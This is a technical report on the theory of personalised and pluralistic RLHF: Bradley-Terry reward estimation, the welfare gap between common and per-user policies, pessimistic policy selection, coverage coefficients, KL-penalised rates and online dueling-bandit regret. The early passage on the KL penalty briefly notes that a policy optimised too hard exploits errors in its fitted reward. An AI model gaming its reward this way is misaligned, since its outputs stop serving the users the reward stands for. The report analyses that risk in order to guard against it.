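# Learning reward models for many kinds of user: regret and sample-complexity bounds for personalised and pluralistic RLHF

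## The problem: one learning system, several kinds of user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. It suits tasks where people can tell a better output from a worse one but cannot specify in advance what a good one is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) with two responses and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Finally, they train the model to produce responses that score highly. The result is a policy, a rule that picks a response given a prompt.

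In the last step developers usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Developers need the penalty because the fitted reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised too hard for high scores ends up exploiting the errors in that reward. Many theorems omit the penalty, and the definitions below do too.

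RLHF is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert describes its role as mainly teaching the model a style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Users differ persistently on these matters, but the standard recipe fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and treats disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward also settles the disagreement, making trade-offs between people without showing how. Two lines of research address this problem. Personalised RLHF gives different users different responses, while pluralistic RLHF keeps a single policy and tries to take every kind of user into account.

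The following example illustrates the quantities, using the author's own numbers and arithmetic. A chatbot receives one prompt, a question about how vaccines work, and can return a short or long answer. It has two types of user.

| User type | Share of users | Reward for the short answer | Reward for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Thorough | 40% | 0 | 4 |

### From choices to rewards

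Nobody observes these rewards directly. Developers observe choices, and they need an assumption that links the two. Almost all of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which a user of type $m$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P_m(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_m(x,y)-r_m(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so a user who finds two responses equally good picks at random. In the example, a brief user chooses the short answer with probability $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, and a thorough user chooses the long one with probability $\sigma(4)\approx 0.98$. Developers fit the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

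The choice probabilities determine rewards only up to a constant for each user type and prompt. Adding any number $b_m(x)$ to $r_m(x,y)$ for every response leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $b_m(x)$ cancels in the difference in rewards. The probabilities do fix that difference, which inverting the formula gives as $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. The constant does not matter when the task is to find one user's favourite response. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that it leaves both the top-ranked response and the choice probabilities unchanged. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove the ambiguity by convention, requiring the weights in their linear reward function to sum to zero.

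Preference comparisons do not establish how levels of reward compare between types of user. They can establish that thorough users prefer the long answer by 4 points, but not that a thorough user with a long answer is better off than a brief user with a short one. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may change which policy is best under their objectives.

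The rewards of different types may also not be in the same unit. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) mentions a variant of the model in which a "rationality parameter" multiplies each person's reward. Doubling the parameter and halving the reward leaves the person's choices unchanged. The 4 in the table might therefore mean that thorough users care twice as much as brief users do, or that they care equally and read the two answers more attentively. Any average over types assumes that they care twice as much.

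### Who is asking, and what the system can observe

"Context" has two meanings in this literature. Kang uses it for the prompt, while Lee and colleagues use it for what the system has on record about the person, such as age or education. The two need separate names because a policy always has the prompt but only sometimes has information about who sent it. In this report, "user context" means the information about the person.

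A user type is a set of users who share one reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) introduces types because no realistic dataset holds enough comparisons from each individual to learn each individual's reward separately. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from $N$ users who each have their own reward function, and looks for structure that those functions share. Lee and colleagues describe a user by a vector of traits and let the reward depend on how the traits interact with features of the response. Their model includes $M$ user types as a special case, in which the vector has $M$ entries, with a 1 for the user's type and 0 elsewhere.

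What a system can achieve depends on when it has this information. Sometimes the policy takes the type as an input, written $\pi(y\mid x,m)$. Chatbots with user accounts come fairly close to this. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point to custom instructions, settings and persistent memory as user context that such systems already have. These clues to a user's type vary in quality. In the example, a stored request for brief answers is enough to identify the type, but the user's age probably is not.

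In other systems the policy is $\pi(y\mid x)$, and everyone who sends the same prompt gets a response drawn from the same distribution. Sometimes this is because the system lacks information about its users. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that learned from the feedback of college students, whose traits the developers recorded, and then answers preschool children, about whom it has no data. In other cases the designers choose to have a single policy. Zhong and colleagues assume that every comparison is labelled with the party it came from, but they still want one collective policy. One reason for this choice, given by Shirali and colleagues, is that a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than catering to each user. In both cases the training data may contain type labels that the finished policy never uses.

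Finally, users may have types that nobody has recorded, so the system must infer them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats group membership as a hidden variable and estimates the groups and their rewards together from the training comparisons, which is hard when the data are anonymous. Other methods infer types at the time of use. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a learner that estimates a new person's reward function from a few of that person's comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compresses a user's choices into a hidden variable and trains a policy that takes this variable as input.

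### Measuring what users lose

Theorems also differ in when learning happens. In the offline setting, developers collect all comparisons first, fit the rewards, train a policy and stop. Zhu and colleagues work this way, and so do Zhong and colleagues, because they consider good human feedback slow and expensive to collect. In the online setting, learning continues during use. In each round of Kang's version, a user and a prompt arrive at random, the current policy draws several responses for that user, the user picks one, and the system refits its rewards. An online learner's responses determine what data it gets, and users are exposed to its mistakes while it learns.

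Both settings need a measure of how well a policy does. Let $w_m$ be the share of users of type $m$. The value of a policy is the reward it brings on average over users and prompts:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)}\big[r_m(x,y)\big].$$

A policy that ignores the type fits the same formula, with the same $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for every $m$. Now let $\Pi$ be the set of policies under consideration and $\pi^\star$ the one in $\Pi$ with the highest value. The suboptimality of a finished policy $\hat\pi$ is

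$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi).$$

Regret adds up the same shortfall over the rounds of online learning, where $\pi_t$ is the policy in use in round $t$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per round stays constant, whereas if it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss falls towards zero. In the offline setting, sample complexity is the number of comparisons $n$ that suffices for $\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_n)\le\varepsilon$ to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy learned from $n$ comparisons. Many guarantees bound suboptimality by $C/\sqrt{n}$ for some constant $C$, so about $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ comparisons are enough, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number.

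All three definitions use the benchmark $\pi^\star$, so their values depend on how it is chosen. Consider a chatbot that always gives the long answer. If $\Pi$ contains only common policies, the chatbot's suboptimality is zero, and so is its regret after any number of rounds. If $\Pi$ also contains personalised policies, its suboptimality is 1.2 per prompt on average, and its regret over a thousand prompts is 1,200. For a user who prefers brief answers, the loss is 2 on every prompt when the benchmark is the answer that suits such users.

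The weights given to user types matter as much as the set of policies. With 60% brief users, the long answer is the better common choice, with an average reward of 1.6 against 1.2 for the short one. The short answer is better once brief users exceed two thirds of the population. That threshold changes if types are weighted equally regardless of size, as Zhong and colleagues do while calling it a normative choice, or if the average is replaced with another welfare function (a rule for combining the types' rewards into one number).

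A policy can beat its benchmark. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types that prefer different responses. Each type gets reward 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Every fixed lottery over the two responses has a value of one half, while a policy that receives the type as input can choose the favourite each time and has a value of 1. This policy has negative suboptimality relative to the best fixed lottery.

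Published guarantees use different benchmarks. Kang measures regret against each user's own best response. Zhong and colleagues measure suboptimality against the best single policy under the designer's chosen welfare function. Lee and colleagues define a policy's value both ways, with and without the user's traits as an input. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which $M$ agents act in environments with the same dynamics but different rewards. It bounds regret against each agent's personal optimum, however much the rewards differ. It contrasts this with an earlier algorithm in the same field that learns one consensus policy, which falls further short of those optima as the rewards diverge. Two bounds can therefore shrink at the same rate in the number of comparisons and still guarantee different things to a particular user.

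### The gap that more data cannot close

In the example, the best personalised policy gives brief users the short answer and thorough users the long one, for a value of $0.6\times2+0.4\times4=2.8$. A common policy that gives the short answer with probability $q$ has value $1.2q+1.6(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0$, where it equals 1.6. The best common policy therefore always gives the long answer, and its value is 1.2 lower than the personalised policy's. Brief users bear all of this loss although they are the majority, because the difference in reward between the two answers is larger for thorough users on the Bradley-Terry scale.

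For a single prompt the gap has a general form:

$$G=\sum_{m} w_m\max_{y} r_m(y)\;-\;\max_{y}\sum_{m} w_m\,r_m(y).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when some response is a favourite of every type. The unknown constants $b_m$ cancel, so the ambiguity in the rewards does not affect its size. Brodkey and colleagues use the same kind of quantity, which they call residual welfare loss, to measure disagreement within a group.

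The number of comparisons appears nowhere in $G$. For any learned common policy $\hat\pi$, the loss against the best personalised policy splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^\star_{\text{personal}})-J(\hat\pi)=G+\big[J(\pi^\star_{\text{common}})-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

More training data can shrink the bracket to zero, and does nothing to $G$.

A compromise response may help. Suppose the chatbot could also write a medium-length answer worth 1.5 to brief users and 3 to thorough ones. Its average reward is 2.1, which beats the long answer and cuts the gap from 1.2 to 0.7. But a compromise is not always the best choice. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who want summaries. One type gives a long summary a reward of 4, another gives a short one 4, the third mildly prefers medium length, and all three give a medium summary 1. The medium summary averages 1, while the long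 and short ones each average 4/3, so the best common policy gives two of the three types a length they don't prefer. Personalised summaries would average 3.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result about ordinary RLHF, which trains a policy on one reward fitted to everybody. They define a group's alignment gap as how far this policy falls short of the group's best policy, measured by the group's own reward. Their lower bound on the gap applies in the limit of unlimited data. It is larger the more distinctive the group's preferences are and the smaller the group's share of the population. The policy need not be the best common policy, so the gap can include an extra loss from the way a single fitted reward mixes people's choices. In their experiment on movie reviews, a majority preferred positive sentiment and a minority preferred concise text. The model trained on a single reward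 wrote very positive text but did not learn to be concise.

Information about the person asking reduces the gap. Suppose the chatbot's developers know both reward functions but not which type a new user is. They ask the user to compare a short and a long answer once, and the chatbot then gives whichever length the user picked. Brief users get the answer they want 88% of the time and thorough users 98% of the time, so the average reward is about 2.63. One comparison from the user has cut the loss from 1.2 to 0.17. If the user makes three independent comparisons and the chatbot gives the length picked at least twice, the loss falls to about 0.05.

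## From comparisons to a guarantee for one user type

Suppose every comparison comes from users of one type. Zhu and colleagues proved how far a policy learned from $n$ such comparisons can fall short of that type's best policy. They first bound the error in the estimated reward, then choose a policy cautiously, so that the shortfall depends on this error and on how well the data cover the best policy. The bounds for several types build on this argument.

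### Estimating the reward

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The function $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into $d$ numbers, called features. The learner is given $\phi$ and has to estimate only the weights $\theta$. For a language model, $\phi$ is usually the pre-trained network without its last layer. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weight vectors length at most $B$, all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, with $R=LB$.

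For the $i$-th comparison, let $z_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the user chose the first and $-1$ otherwise. Maximum likelihood picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise

$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(s_i\,\theta^\top z_i\big).$$

The proof measures the distance between $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$ with a norm that depends on the data:

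$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top z_i\big)^2,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top.$$

This is the average squared error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs that people compared. It can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about other pairs.

Two facts together bound this distance. The first is that noise in users' choices is unlikely to move the gradient of $\ell$ at $\theta^\star$ far from zero. The gradient would be exactly zero if the choices matched their probabilities. Instead, comparison $i$ adds $z_i$ times the gap between the actual choice (1 or 0) and its probability. These gaps have mean zero and never exceed 1 in size. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gradient's length in the matching norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.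 The bound depends on the dimension $d$ because the noise can push the estimate in $d$ directions.

The second fact concerns curvature. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top\ \succeq\ \gamma\,\Sigma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. A loss that curves strongly has a well-defined minimum, which a little noise cannot move far. In symbols, $\gamma\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2$ is at most the length of the gradient times $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma$. Dividing gives

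$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma\ \le\ \rho_n:=\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some universal constant $C$. The weights within distance $\rho_n$ of $\hat\theta$ form a confidence ellipsoid, which contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they seldom did. If they never differed in some direction, the ellipsoid has no limit there. Zhu and colleagues handle that case by adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, which adds a term $\lambda B^2$ under the square root.

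The result generalises a 2015 theorem by Shah and colleagues, in which every item has its own score. It relies on the reward being linear. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves and does not shrink as $n$ grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

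The greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has one prompt, four responses and true weights $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ against A, 1 against C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 against B |
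| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so the data determine its weight very precisely. The weight of the first feature depends on the single comparison of B with C. C is better by 1 point, but under the Bradley-Terry model the user still picks B with probability 0.27. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive and the greedy policy chooses A or B, which is at least 1 point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B do not correct this error. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. By the author's arithmetic, it approaches about 0.27 as $n$ grows.

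The error bound holds throughout. Only one comparison in $n$ involves the first feature, so a large mistake about its weight adds little to the average squared error. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that the estimation error shrank as the number of comparisons grew from 10 to 500, but the greedy policy's loss did not.

This is a general problem, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes for a learner choosing among options with noisy estimated rewards. A poor option with very few samples can get the highest estimate by luck, even when the data contain plenty of evidence for a good one.

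### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Pessimism replaces each policy's estimated value with the lowest value that the confidence ellipsoid allows. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives. Its pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta:\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma\le\rho_n}\theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)=\hat\theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)-\rho_n\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

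The last term penalises uncertainty. The fixed vector $v$ holds the features of a reference response, and is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

With C as the reference in the example, the penalty for D is about $\rho_n$, which falls to zero as comparisons accumulate. The penalty for A and B is about $\rho_n\sqrt n$, which never shrinks, because all the evidence about the first feature comes from a single comparison. A lucky win for B therefore no longer decides the outcome, and the policy's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

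The general proof is short. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value, and let $J'(\pi)$ be the true value of $\pi$ relative to the reference. Then

$$J'(\pi^\star)-J'(\hat\pi)=\big[J'(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The third is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, since the lowest plausible value cannot then exceed the true one. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Both the true weights and the worst plausible ones lie within $\rho_n$ of $\hat\theta$, so this amount is at most $2\rho_n$ times the length of $\bar\phi(\pi^\star)-v$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Hence

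$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\rho_n\Lambda=\frac{2C\Lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Lambda=\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^\star)-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The number $\Lambda$, called the coverage coefficient, concerns only the best policy. For a greedy policy, the third bracket can be positive, and bounding it requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, which in practice means all policies. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) find the same difference in coverage requirements when people give numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

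The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$ on both sides. So even when the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

### Coverage depends on what the type likes

Response D in the example never appears in the data, but its coverage coefficient is close to 1 because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and the data contain many comparisons of A with B. A response missing from the data does no harm if we can infer its reward from comparisons of other responses.

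The situation is different when a feature hardly varies in the data. Return to the chatbot with brief and thorough users, and give its answers two features: whether the answer is long, and whether it cites references. (This example and its arithmetic are the author's.) Brief users like a short answer without references best, and thorough users like a long answer with them. Each type supplies its own comparisons, all of which include a long answer without references. In a share $1-p$ of them the alternative is a short answer without references, and in a share $p$ it is a long answer with references. Taking the long answer without references as the reference response, the coverage coefficients are

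$$\Lambda_{\text{brief}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}},\qquad \Lambda_{\text{thorough}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

If references appear in 1% of comparisons, the coefficients are about 1.005 and 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given suboptimality grows with the square of the coefficient, so thorough users must supply 99 times as many as brief users to get the same guarantee. If references never appear, the coefficient for thorough users is infinite. The learner can then estimate precisely how much they like length, but it can't estimate how much they like references. The pessimistic policy gives them long answers without references. If references are worth 1 point to them, they lose 1 point on every prompt, however large the dataset.

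Other definitions extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Park and colleagues define a coefficient for each user as the largest ratio, over all candidate reward functions, of the error on a target policy's responses to the root-mean-square error on the data. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a stricter version that must hold for every response. They note that, for linear rewards, a well-designed way of sampling responses keeps the square of that coefficient proportional to $d$. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases if they can choose what to show people, but not if they inherit a dataset.

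### The slope constant

Summaries of such results usually state the rate as $\sqrt{d/n}$ and leave out $1/\gamma$. Two rewards between $-R$ and $R$ can differ by as much as $2R$, so the weakest slope is

$$\gamma=\sigma'(2R)=\frac{1}{2+e^{2R}+e^{-2R}}.$$

It is about 1/9.5 at $R=1$ and 1/405 at $R=3$. At $R=5$ its inverse is about 22,028, which *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as an example of how large the inverse can become.

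The slope matters because it is hard to estimate the strength of a preference when a user almost always picks the same answer. If the gap between a user's rewards for two answers grows from 0 to 1, the chance of picking the better one rises from 50% to 73%. If the gap grows from 4 to 5, the chance rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and detecting such a small change takes many more comparisons.

Published versions of the constant need checking. Zhu and colleagues give $LB$ in the exponents of their stated error bound, but their proof has $2LB$, which is correct for a difference between two rewards. Park and colleagues define a constant $\kappa$ as the inverse of the weakest slope, but give the slope itself for the logistic function. By their definition, $\kappa$ should be 9.5 at $R=1$, not 0.105. This error affects their bound for features learned from many users, which contains the ratio $\kappa^2/\eta^2$,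 where $\eta$ equals the weakest slope in the logistic case. The ratio is about 8,200 under their definition of $\kappa$, rather than the 1 that the printed value gives.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and large enough $n$, every method has suboptimality of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on at least one problem with coverage coefficient at most $\Lambda$. To prove this, they construct a set of problems with $d/3$ prompts. For each prompt, either of two responses may be slightly better, and one of the two appears in only a small share of the comparisons. No method can reliably determine which is better from so few observations.

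This matches the upper bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$, so they call pessimism optimal up to constant factors. But the lower bound has no $1/\gamma$ factor. The rewards in the hard problems are all close to zero, where the logistic slope is near its maximum of 1/4. These two bounds don't show whether large rewards make learning harder by a factor of $1/\gamma$.

The factor seems too pessimistic for two reasons. The proof uses the weakest slope for every comparison, including those between nearly equal responses, and it assumes the largest possible noise in each choice. A user who picks the better response 98% of the time makes choices with very little variance, and under the Bradley-Terry model that variance equals the slope. Zhu and colleagues give the limiting distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate for large $n$, which accounts for this. The author derives from it a limiting estimation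 error of at most about $\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$, which replaces $1/\gamma$ with $1/\sqrt\gamma$. At $R=3$ that reduces the factor from 405 to 20.

Developers can do better still if they choose the comparisons as they go, which an existing dataset does not allow. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential factor in earlier online bounds to the step that divides an error in choice probabilities by the slope. They avoid this factor by periodically updating the policy that supplies the second response in each pair, so that both responses are of similar quality and the user's choice is informative. Their bound grows polynomially with the range of rewards.

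### From a number of comparisons to a guarantee

This example uses $d=10$ features, a coverage coefficient of 2, rewards between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, so $\log(1/\delta)\approx3$. It sets the universal constant $C$ to 1, because Zhu and colleagues give no value for it, and drops the $\lambda$ term and the factor of 2 in front of the bound. The results therefore indicate how the guarantee scales, but they are not certified losses.

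With 10,000 comparisons, the statistical part is $\sqrt{13/10{,}000}\approx0.036$. Dividing by the slope (multiplying by 9.5) gives an ellipsoid radius of 0.34, and multiplying that by the coverage coefficient gives a suboptimality bound of about 0.69. The worst possible loss is 2, so this is a rather weak guarantee for so many comparisons on only ten features. Using the large-sample factor $1/\sqrt\gamma$ instead reduces the suboptimality bound to 0.22. The lower bound, also with its constant set to 1, is 0.06.

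The next table shows how many comparisons bring the suboptimality down to 0.1 as the range of rewards grows, with everything else unchanged.

| $R$ | Most lopsided choice | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons, using $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons, using $1/\sqrt\gamma$ (large-sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 470,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 17 million | 290,000 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 405 | 850 million | 2.1 million |

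Halving the coverage coefficient would divide every count by four, and doubling the number of features would less than double each count. The range of rewards has by far the largest effect, and bounds of the form $\sqrt{d/n}$ omit it.

### What a KL penalty changes

Pessimism is hard to implement with a large neural network because it requires searching over all plausible reward functions. Zhu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF partly substitutes for pessimism by keeping the policy near responses that the data cover. Later work has made this precise and derived a different rate.

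Zhao and colleagues measure suboptimality on the KL-penalised objective and show that the number of comparisons needed then grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, rather than as $1/\varepsilon^2$ without the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A small error in the reward shifts these probabilities slightly, and near the maximum a slight shift lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. The squared estimation error falls as $1/n$, so the loss does too. Their lower bound implies that the faster rate can apply only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $\beta$, so a weaker penalty requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ before the rate can improve.

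The penalty also makes the greedy approach work. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the policy that is optimal for the estimated reward with the penalty included. Whenever the estimated reward lies between 0 and 1, this policy's probability for any response is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the starting model's. If the data cover the starting model, they therefore also cover every policy the learner could choose, up to that factor. This bound does not apply to the four-response example, where the greedy policy has no penalty and puts all its probability on one response.

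However, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require contains the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, where $\eta=1/\beta$. This factor is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about $8\times10^{10}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Pessimism avoids this exponential factor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) lists the current offline rates. The pessimistic bound is proportional to $\eta/n$ times a squared coverage coefficient, while the greedy bound contains $\eta e^{\eta}/n$.

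These faster rates also use a different benchmark, the best penalised policy, which is not the policy that users like best. Suppose the starting model gives short and long answers equally often and $\beta=1$. For brief users, whose rewards are 2 and 0, the best penalised policy gives the short answer 88% of the time. Its suboptimality is zero by the definitions in these theorems, but brief users still lose 0.24 points per prompt compared with always getting the short answer.

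## How reward errors add up over rounds when several types arrive

Now suppose that the chatbot learns online, while people use it. In each of $T$ rounds one user arrives with a prompt. The chatbot knows the user's type and shows two responses, and the user picks one. It keeps a separate reward estimate for each of the $M$ types and updates only the estimate for the type that has just arrived. The types then neither help nor hinder each other, so the total regret is a sum of one-type regrets:

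$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Reg}_m(T_m),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}T_m=T,$$

where $T_m$ is the number of rounds in which type $m$ arrives. The benchmark is each type's own best response. Because the user reads both responses, a round's regret is the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two shown.

Researchers call the one-type problem a contextual dueling bandit. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) gives the first regret bounds for it that allow infinitely many possible responses. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of the first step. Both papers assume everyone shares one reward function, and the extension to $M$ types below is this report's own.

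### The regret of one round

Take a single type with linear rewards, and let its feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, so that rewards lie between −1 and 1. After $n$ comparisons with feature differences $z_1,\dots,z_n$, define

$$V=4I+\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top.$$

This is the matrix $\Sigma$ of the offline analysis without the division by $n$, plus a multiple of the identity. It grows as comparisons accumulate. Saha and Gopalan show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights satisfy $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_V\le\alpha$ in every round, where

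$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2n}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}$$

and $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. (The $4I$ adds a constant to $\alpha$, which the author leaves out.) The offline radius had no logarithm of $n$. It appears here because the system chooses each pair in the light of earlier answers, and because the bound must hold in all rounds at once. With $M$ types, $\delta/M$ replaces $\delta$, which adds only $\log M$ under the square root.

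For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the current prompt, define the confidence width

$$U(y,y')=\alpha\,\big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The estimated difference in reward between $y$ and $y'$ is wrong by at most $U(y,y')$. Di and colleagues let the system show the pair that maximises

$$\hat r(y)+\hat r(y')+U(y,y'),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward. Let $(y_1,y_2)$ be that pair and $y^\star$ the response that the user would like best. Then

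$$r(y^\star)-r(y_1)\ \le\ \hat r(y^\star)-\hat r(y_1)+U(y^\star,y_1)\ \le\ \hat r(y_2)-\hat r(y_1)+U(y_1,y_2).$$

The first inequality uses the width. The second holds because the chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair $(y^\star,y_1)$. Swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives the same statement about $y_2$:

$$r(y^\star)-r(y_2)\ \le\ \hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)+U(y_1,y_2).$$

Averaging the two lines cancels the estimated rewards, so the regret of the round is at most $U(y_1,y_2)$. A round can therefore have large regret only if the system was very uncertain about the pair it showed, and in that case the user's answer removes much of the uncertainty.

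### The elliptical potential lemma

The next step is to add up the widths. Let $V_i$ be the matrix before the $i$-th comparison, and let $s_i=\|z_i\|^2_{V_i^{-1}}$, which is the squared width without the factor $\alpha^2$. The elliptical potential lemma states that

$$\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\ \le\ 2d\log\Big(1+\frac nd\Big),$$

whatever pairs the system shows and in whatever order.

The proof tracks the determinant of $V$, which starts at $4^d$. Adding $z_iz_i^\top$ multiplies the determinant by exactly $1+s_i$, so after $n$ comparisons it equals $4^d\prod_i(1+s_i)$. Each $z_i$ has length at most 2, so the trace of the final matrix is at most $4d+4n$. For a given trace, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so it is at most $(4+4n/d)^d$. Combining this bound with the product formula gives $\sum_i\log(1+s_i)\le d\log(1+n/d)$. The lemma follows because each $s_i$ is at most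 1 and $s\le2\log(1+s)$ for $0\le s\le1$.

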